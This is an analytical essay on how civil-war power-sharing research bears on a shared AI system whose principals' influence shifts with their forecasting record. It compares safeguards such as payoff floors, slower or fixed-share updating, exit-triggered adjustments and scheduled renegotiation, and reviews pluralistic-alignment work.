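The duration of a guarantee may matter more than the number of guarantees. Johnson, in *Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection*, examined 168 pairs of governments and rebel groups that signed settlements between 1975 and 2015. Johnson counted a conflict as over if the fighting stopped within six months and stayed stopped for at least five years, which happened in 72 pairs, or 43%. The study separates coalitions that expire after a transition, usually at an election, from constitutional guarantees that continue whoever wins. For an otherwise average conflict, the predicted chances of ending it were:

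| Political power-sharing in the settlement | Predicted chance that the conflict ends |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| Transitional coalition only | 22% |
| Constitutional guarantees only | 94% |

Johnson attributes the gap to the rebels' position. A government has an army and usually an advantage in elections, while rebels become weaker as they disarm. If their places in government end with an election they expect to lose, their best time to break the agreement is before they give up their weapons. This is the same commitment problem, but the election sets a date for it. South Sudan's agreements of 2015 and 2018 both set up transitional governments that were to end with elections.

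In Johnson's illustrative list of 16 African settlements, all eight with constitutional guarantees ended their conflicts and all eight with transitional coalitions failed. This split may overstate how much the terms mattered. One of the successes is Angola's 2002 agreement, which the rebels signed weeks after the army killed their leader, Jonas Savimbi. Military defeat explains that peace at least as well as the terms do. Johnson found no clear sign that measurable conditions, such as the rebels' strength, determined which kind of settlement they got, though unmeasured conditions may have.

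Angola also provides the nearest parallel to a settled bet. In 1991 the government and Savimbi's rebels agreed to let an election decide who would rule, and each side expected to win. In the first round, in September 1992, Savimbi received about 40% of the vote and the president almost 50%. United Nations observers judged the election generally free and fair, but Savimbi, who still had an army, alleged fraud and went back to war. A poor forecast of an election is different from a poor model of the world, but the loser has the same incentive to go back on the deal.

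Gates and colleagues tested inclusive institutions, which share central power, dispersive institutions, which give power to regions, and constraining institutions, which limit what governments can do. They found that only constraining institutions reduce civil war, but the causation may run the other way. Strøm, Gates and colleagues (2017) report in *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint* that constraining institutions are comparatively rare in countries with current or recent civil conflicts, while inclusive ones are common there. Countries may find it easier to build independent courts because they are already peaceful, and governments may bring rivals into the cabinet because they already fear a war.

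The effects of inclusion on conflict may also cancel out. Bormann and colleagues found that when a government includes more of a country's ethnic groups, excluded groups are less likely to rebel but the governing partners are more likely to fight each other. Their data contained 35 conflicts with excluded groups and 15 between partners. The conflicts in Lebanon in 1975 and South Sudan in 2016 were between partners. If every interested party helped govern a shared AI system, no one would be excluded, so its designers should worry more about conflict between partners.

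Researchers disagree on what counts as power-sharing. *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building* (Sambanis, 2020) compares studies of roughly the same period that found nine, more than 30, and 53 cases of power-sharing after civil war. One prominent dataset treats Cyprus from 1975 to 2010 as a leading example of inclusive power-sharing because its 1960 constitution is technically still in force, although Turkish Cypriots had left the government more than a decade before 1975. Bormann and colleagues take their information on formal rules from the same dataset but also check which groups actually held office.

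When Sambanis repeated one analysis with a different list of civil wars, the estimated effects of power-sharing changed drastically. He concludes that studies of this kind cannot establish what power-sharing causes, because no one has found a good way to separate its effects from the conditions that lead governments to adopt it.

Cederman, Hug and Wucherpfennig (2022) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Conclusions for Theory and Policy*, the last chapter of a book on ethnic inclusion and civil war. They find that sharing power in practice, whether in the central government or through regional autonomy, reduces conflict on average. In a review of the book, Gent praises it for examining what governments did as well as what their constitutions required, and for using methods that account for governments choosing when to share power.

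Cederman and colleagues add that power-sharing may work best before any violence. This is encouraging for two states that have disagreed about a security system but never fought each other. It also fits Lebanon, where parity came too late to prevent the war.

### Soldiers, leaders and foreign backers

Outsiders shaped each of these failures. Turkey backed the Turkish Cypriots, Syria helped impose the Taif Agreement, and Britain designed and suspended Northern Ireland's institutions. In South Sudan, the 2018 agreement weakened partly because foreign governments had turned their attention to other wars, according to allAfrica's analysis of the elections.

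Sambanis describes research he did with two colleagues that tries to measure foreign influence. They found that giving rebels regional autonomy after a civil war was associated with a higher risk of renewed war if foreign states had helped the rebels, and a lower risk if those states had helped the government. One possible reason is that a group with a foreign backer has better alternatives to a settlement, so it is harder to satisfy. He regards the results as informative but inconclusive.

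A rival developer could similarly unsettle the partnership between an AI system's principals, even if its offer were not hostile. If another company offered to build the coastal state its own system, the coastal state could ask for more capacity, and the inland state might begin to doubt that the coastal state meant to stay.

Leaders in these arrangements had choices that a formula leaves out. Faulkner accepted more at Sunningdale than his voters would support, and Kiir could have kept Machar in office. Under Critch and Russell's rule, no inland leader decides to humiliate the coast, which may make the coast's loss easier to bear. But inland leaders also cannot choose to hold back unless the contract allows it.

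The greatest difference between these cases and an AI system is armed force. Machar and Savimbi had soldiers, and people who lost office in Cyprus or Lebanon had reason to fear for their lives. Most partners in an AI system would have neither the means nor the motive to start a war over it. They would be more likely to withhold data, stop paying or build a replacement.

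## Rules that limit the loss of influence, and what they cost

Partners who could leave a shared AI system have good reason to write limits on lost influence into the contract. Every such limit also reduces how much influence a principal can win, and the prospect of winning made the bet attractive. Designers can set a limit in at least seven ways, which differ in whom they protect, what each side gives up in advance and how easily a group could abuse them.

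### Fixed weights and shared beliefs

The strictest limit lets evidence change the system's forecasts but never the weights on interests. This satisfies both people who think agreement based on conflicting beliefs doesn't count and people who want every group to keep equal standing. But it gives up the whole value of the bet, so Alice and Bob each expect 20 instead of 27.

Principals who can't increase their weight by forecasting well may try to benefit by exaggerating what they have at stake. Critch lists this among the problems a workable system would have to solve. Suppose the coastal state claims that a month with all the spare capacity is worth 13 to it, when it is worth 10. At equal weights, giving the coast everything now scores 6.5 and an even split still scores 6, so the coast gets everything every month. Rescaling each state's scores to run from 0 to 1 removes this particular gain.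 The false claim then lowers the coast's score for half the capacity to 0.46, and the even split scores 0.53, compared with 0.5 for giving the coast everything.

### A floor for the loser

A *floor* is a minimum weight or payoff that a group keeps regardless of its forecasting record. In the cake case, the robot could settle the bet half the time and split the cake equally the other half. The loser then expects 10 instead of 0, and the winner expects 25 instead of 30. Before anyone sees the cake, this arrangement is worth 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5 to each of them, compared with 27 for the full bet. Each extra point guaranteed to the loser lowers this value by 0.35 for each side. No other lottery achieves the same floor with a smaller reduction, since none gives the winner more than 25 while giving the loser 10.

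A floor on weight works much worse than a floor on payoffs. If the robot never lets anyone's weight fall below a fifth, the loser still gets no cake, because a person needs a third of the weight to get any. If the floor is above a third, the robot always cuts the cake in half and there is no bet. Only a floor of exactly a third, where the two options tie, allows an outcome in between.

This design meets Mill's condition that nobody should lose their voice completely, and it keeps half of the bet's value to the people who agreed to it. It still fails the no-betting test, because the two payoffs add up to 35 and sharing gives 40. This floor doesn't encourage rash bets. It mixes betting with sharing, so Alice and Bob still have to be more than two-thirds sure of a colour before they prefer the mixture to sharing alone.

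The easier abuse is to split one group into several. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that when a system weights every perspective equally, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even though nobody's opinion has changed. Floors that guarantee each principal a minimum influence have the same weakness, since the coastal state could register its navy and its port authority separately and receive two floors. To prevent this, the contract would have to fix the list of principals or tie each floor to something harder to split, such as population.

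### A slower update

The system could also take each forecast less seriously. Before multiplying a principal's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, the system would raise that probability to a power between 0 and 1:

new weight ∝ old weight × (probability given to what happened)^η.

At η = 1 this is Critch and Russell's original rule, and at η = 0 the weights never change. The group that says 50% when the true chance is 60% would typically hold about 0.2% of the weight after 300 events under the original rule. With η = 0.1 it would hold about 35%, because the ratio of the weights is 420 to the power 0.1, or about 1.8.

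The slower rule only postpones the loss: the same group falls to 1% after about 2,300 events instead of about 230. That delay may be enough protection for a system that will be retired after a few hundred events. It also answers, at least for a while, the complaint that a small error can remove nearly all of a group's influence. But a system that logs 300 events a day would reach 2,300 in little more than a week.

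Slowing the update shrinks a state's lead but doesn't change who is ahead, so it doesn't correct for luck. Suppose attacks hit ports and grids equally often, so that neither state is the better forecaster. With η = 0.1, a state keeps its half of the spare capacity until it is four attacks behind instead of one. After 100 attacks, the chance that the system is still splitting the capacity is 24% instead of 8%, and otherwise one state gets all of it by luck.

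How much the principals lose depends on how many events they expect. Alice and Bob have only one cake, and any power below about 0.32 cancels their bet. Principals with a long series of bets lose less, since a confident principal expects to pull ahead eventually. A principal that wanted to undo the protection could press for more sensors, because ten times as many separate events would exactly offset a power of 0.1.

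### A way back

Under the original rule, a group that falls far behind needs an equally long run of success to catch up. *Fixed-share* updating shortens the way back. The system first does the ordinary multiplication and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Each group then gives up a fixed fraction of its weight, which the system divides equally among the others. With two states and a fraction of 5%, the second step is

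new weight = 0.95 × own weight + 0.05 × the other state's weight.

After the first attack on a power grid, the ordinary step cuts the coastal state's weight from 50% to 25%. The coastal state then gives up 5% of that and receives 5% of the inland state's 75%, which brings it to 27.5%. These transfers almost cancel out when the two states have similar weights, but as the gap grows they increasingly favour the state with less weight. The table shows the coastal state's weight through a run of grid attacks under three rules.

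| | Ordinary rule | Power of 0.1 | Fixed share of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 grid attack | 25% | 47% | 27.5% |
| After 3 in a row | 3.6% | 42% | 10% |
| After 30 in a row | practically none | 3.6% | 7.3% |
| Port attacks in a row then needed to regain half the weight | 30 | 30 | 3 |

Computer scientists developed fixed-share updating to combine forecasts. They usually judge a method by its *regret*, which Abernethy's *Fixed Share Forecaster* defines as the method's loss minus the loss of the best single expert. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) uses a harder comparison, in which the best expert can change several times. Herbster and Warmuth proved limits on how much worse their method can do than someone who knew in advance which expert to follow in each period. For cases where the loss in each round is at most one, they also developed a second method, whose limit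 doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. Both methods need only one weight per expert, so they take little computation.

These guarantees are about the quality of forecasts. They are a good reason to use fixed-share updating when a system decides whose world-model to trust, because an enemy's habits change and a discredited model may become useful again. They don't show that the weight given to anyone's interests should rise and fall in the same way.

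Fixed sharing limits the loss of influence by giving losers something like the fresh start that parties get at an election. It doesn't guarantee that they benefit, since the coastal state still gets no spare capacity at 7.3% of the weight, and a state that kept failing would stay at that weight. Fixed sharing also reduces the reward for modest skill. In the case of the 60% and 50% forecasts, the better group would average only about 54% of the weight, however long the system ran.

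Recent events count for so much that they become worth manipulating. After 30 grid attacks, two port attacks in a row would restore the coastal state's half of the spare capacity, so its government might be tempted to leave two ports open to attack.

### Just enough to stay

Economists have studied contracts that adjust only when somebody would otherwise leave. In *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, Thomas and Worrall (1988) model a firm and a worker who can each break their contract without penalty and use the open labour market, where the wage varies unpredictably. The worker dislikes risk and the firm doesn't mind it, so both gain from a steady wage. In the best contract that neither will ever want to break, each market wage has an interval of acceptable contract wages around it. The contract wage changes only when it is outside the current interval, and then by the smallest amount that brings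 it inside.

Suppose the contract wage is 100. If this year's interval runs from 90 to 105, the wage stays at 100. If a labour shortage moves the interval to between 110 and 125, the wage rises to 110, just enough to keep the worker. If the interval later falls to between 85 and 100, the wage drops to 100, just enough to keep the firm.

A shared AI system could let the weights follow the forecasting record until a principal was about to leave, and then raise that principal's weight just enough to keep it. Suppose again that the coastal state could score 4 a month alone, but that the inland state has no alternative. Judging by its own forecast, the coast would stay without help until grid attacks led port attacks by five. At that point, a one-in-three chance of an even split is enough to keep it for another month, because it still expects to recover. When the lead is six or more, it needs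 an even split in two months out of three. The inland state loses less this way than under a permanent floor of 4, because the system makes no adjustment until the coast is ready to leave.

The rule satisfies a demanding version of the consent view, since every principal prefers to stay at every date, not just when it signs. But it protects a group only as far as the group can protect itself. After Alice sees a green cake, the robot would give her 10 if she could force a result worth 10 to her, and nothing if she could force nothing. Someone who objects to letting bargaining power set the starting weights should object to this rule too.

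The most obvious abuse is threatening to leave. Critch notes that Alice may exaggerate her alternative so that Bob will concede more. If the coastal state convinced the inland state that the coast could score 5 alone, the inland state would have to split the capacity in five months out of six. The coast would gain 1 a month on average, and the inland state's score would fall from about 7.3 to 6.7. To make the claim believable, the coast might keep a second set of engineers it never meant to use, and paying them would use up some of the savings from sharing a system.

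How well such arrangements work in the long run depends on how patient the parties are. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, studied people who insure one another but can't commit to future payments. Anything short of full insurance is wasteful in the long run if they are patient enough, but partial insurance is always the best they can do if they are less patient. A working paper, *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing Without Commitment*, adds that if full insurance is sustainable at all, every efficient arrangement between two people eventually reaches it, and the lack of commitment then no longer matters.

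In the commitment problem, patience made a declining group leave sooner. Here it helps, because the partners' fortunes rise and fall and each expects to need the other again. A coastal state that correctly foresaw a permanent decline could not count on its partners expecting to need it again.

These are also models of people who want to reduce risk. In those that Thomas and Worrall (2007) review in *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market*, people make contracts mainly to share risk. Bet-settling instead exposes Alice and Bob to a new risk. Designers can borrow the rule about moving shares as little as possible, but they can't assume that the efficiency results still hold.

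### Sharing information before signing

Another approach is to reduce disagreement before stakeholders agree on a plan, so that less influence depends on whose forecasts prove right. Critch and Krueger propose services that help stakeholders find out why their beliefs differ and settle what they can beforehand. They cite the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who proved that two ideal reasoners who started from the same prior can come within a margin ε of agreement by exchanging about 1/ε² bits of information. That is roughly 100 bits for a margin of ten percentage points and 10,000 for a margin of one. Critch and Russell's principals start from different priors, so some disagreement may remain however long they talk.

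Sharing information greatly strengthens the consent view, because it removes bets that one side accepts only out of ignorance. It should also appeal to people who distrust agreements based on conflicting beliefs, since fewer of those conflicts remain. But it does not help a group that still disagrees after hearing everything and then turns out to be wrong.

Critch and Russell suggest that principals could exchange information for adjustments to the weights, but an adjustment may not be enough to get them to share. Suppose Bob has seen the baker's order form, and showing it to Alice would lower her confidence in a red cake from 90% to 50%. Bob still gives red a 10% chance. He expects 27 from the bet if he hides the form. If he shows it, Alice values the same bet at only 15 and would rather have half a cake.

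They can still make a smaller bet. Alice gets the cake if it is red, and if it is green, the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to share it or give it all to Bob. This bet is worth 20 to Alice and 22.5 to Bob. Any deal that gave Bob more would leave Alice worse off than sharing. Bob therefore loses at least 4.5 if Alice is shown the form, and no change in the starting weights can make up for that loss. Alice would have to compensate him in some other way, or both would have to accept a contract that becomes void if either hid evidence.

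Stakeholders may also hold back because they fear revealing confusions or biases that others could exploit. Critch and Krueger suggest letting them disclose these only to the AI system, which requires a great deal of trust in the system. They also warn that a service which pushes too hard for agreement can produce groupthink, and that research on how people change their minds can help manipulators. But if a system becomes very good at finding plans that people accept despite their disagreements, people have less reason to discuss those disagreements and find out who is right, and their beliefs may become less accurate.

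### Scheduled renegotiation

The contract could also expire, for example if the two states reset their weights to one half every January. Each state would then expect, by its own forecast, to average about 8.7 a month over the year. That is less than the nearly 10 a month it would eventually expect without resets, but much more than the 6 it would get from a permanent even split. The reset gives the loser little protection, though. If every attack hits a power grid, the coast gets half the capacity each January and none for the other eleven months.

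Renegotiation does more than a reset because the states can also submit new world-models. It is the best answer to the complaint that a later government can lose influence through forecasts it never made. It also fits LaCroix's (2026) argument, in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, that no technical design can settle whose interests an AI system serves, and that institutions have to keep managing the question in ways that let affected communities contest the answer. LaCroix's principals include the people a system affects as well as its owners, and in predictive policing the communities most affected have the least power to correct the model. On this view, a meeting open only to the two governments would include too few parties.

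A policy that the partners negotiate only once may destroy options they need for later bargaining. When the weights are 27 to 1 against the coast, the system will scrap port sensors whenever the inland state gains more than 1/27 of what the coast loses. By the next meeting, there may be no port defences left to bargain over, and equal weights will not bring them back quickly. One remedy is to make the system penalise actions that reduce its ability to serve any of its principals later. The states would then pay to maintain some unused equipment.

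The contract must also specify what happens if the talks fail. If the existing weights continue, the leading state has no reason to concede, but if they return to one half, the trailing state can wait. Either side could also time a crisis for the month of the talks, or threaten to leave when its partner depends on it most. Frequent meetings give each side more chances to use these tactics, while rare ones leave a state that has lost influence unprotected for longer.

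### What current alignment research does

Researchers in *pluralistic alignment* try to make AI systems reflect the differing values of the people they serve. Most of their methods treat those values as fixed. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (May 2026), Freedman proposes a way to keep up with changing values without retraining the whole system.

Freedman's method uses people's choices between pairs of possible answers to learn a small number of value dimensions, and it describes each person by how much they care about each one. A jury simulated from these descriptions then ranks several answers drafted by the AI, and a voting rule picks the winner. Later, researchers can ask new people a few of the original questions and add them to the pool of jurors. This takes little work because the dimensions stay the same.

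The method's "weights" describe what a juror values, and every juror has one ballot. The jury's membership changes over time. In the version that Freedman analyses mathematically, jurors leave after a fixed number of rounds, whatever they have said or predicted. Keeping them longer makes the jury larger but less up to date. If the population's values move by at most δ in a round and jurors stay for ω rounds, outdated jurors add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the gap between the jury's values and the public's. With five rounds, that limit is 2δ. Errors in estimating each juror's values and in sampling the population add to the gap.

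Freedman tested the idea on invented people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with values set by hand. On a question about gender equality, juries drawn from a single century chose a different answer for each century under all four voting rules. A jury drawn equally from all three centuries most often chose the sixteenth-century answer under two of the rules and the twentieth-century answer under the other two. The twenty-first-century answer didn't win under any rule. The test is small and artificial, as Freedman acknowledges, but it shows that equal representation doesn't determine whose view prevails.

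Wu and Bodhwani's survey covers 70 works on pluralistic alignment and neighbouring subjects up to October 2026. They distinguish several aims that call for different weights, such as matching how common each view is, giving each view equal visibility, protecting minorities and helping the worst-served group. Their general formula for combining groups' answers allows the weights to differ between questions. They address change over time mainly as drift in people's preferences. When these researchers measure accuracy, they usually measure how well a model predicts people's preferences, not how well people predict events.

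Neither Freedman's pipeline nor any of the aims in the survey ties a group's influence to its forecasting record. The systems in both sources mostly choose answers to questions, and nobody asks the people behind them to sign a contract based on their forecasts.

Beliefs still influence the method indirectly, because people's rankings reflect both what they want and what they expect. A coastal juror may prefer "guard the ports" because of a forecast. If a run of grid attacks changes that juror's mind, a new survey will record the new ranking, and the juror's ballot will count as much as before. In this respect the method resembles fixed weights more than bet-settling. But the old forecast continues to affect the result until somebody runs the survey, and a juror who never changes their mind can keep voting on the basis of that forecast until their term ends.

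A group can still lose influence under this method if its share of recruits shrinks, so anyone who wants to abuse the method would try to control recruitment. Freedman warns that a system could look democratic while misrepresenting the people it serves if its designers choose the jurors, questions and voting rule without enough public input.
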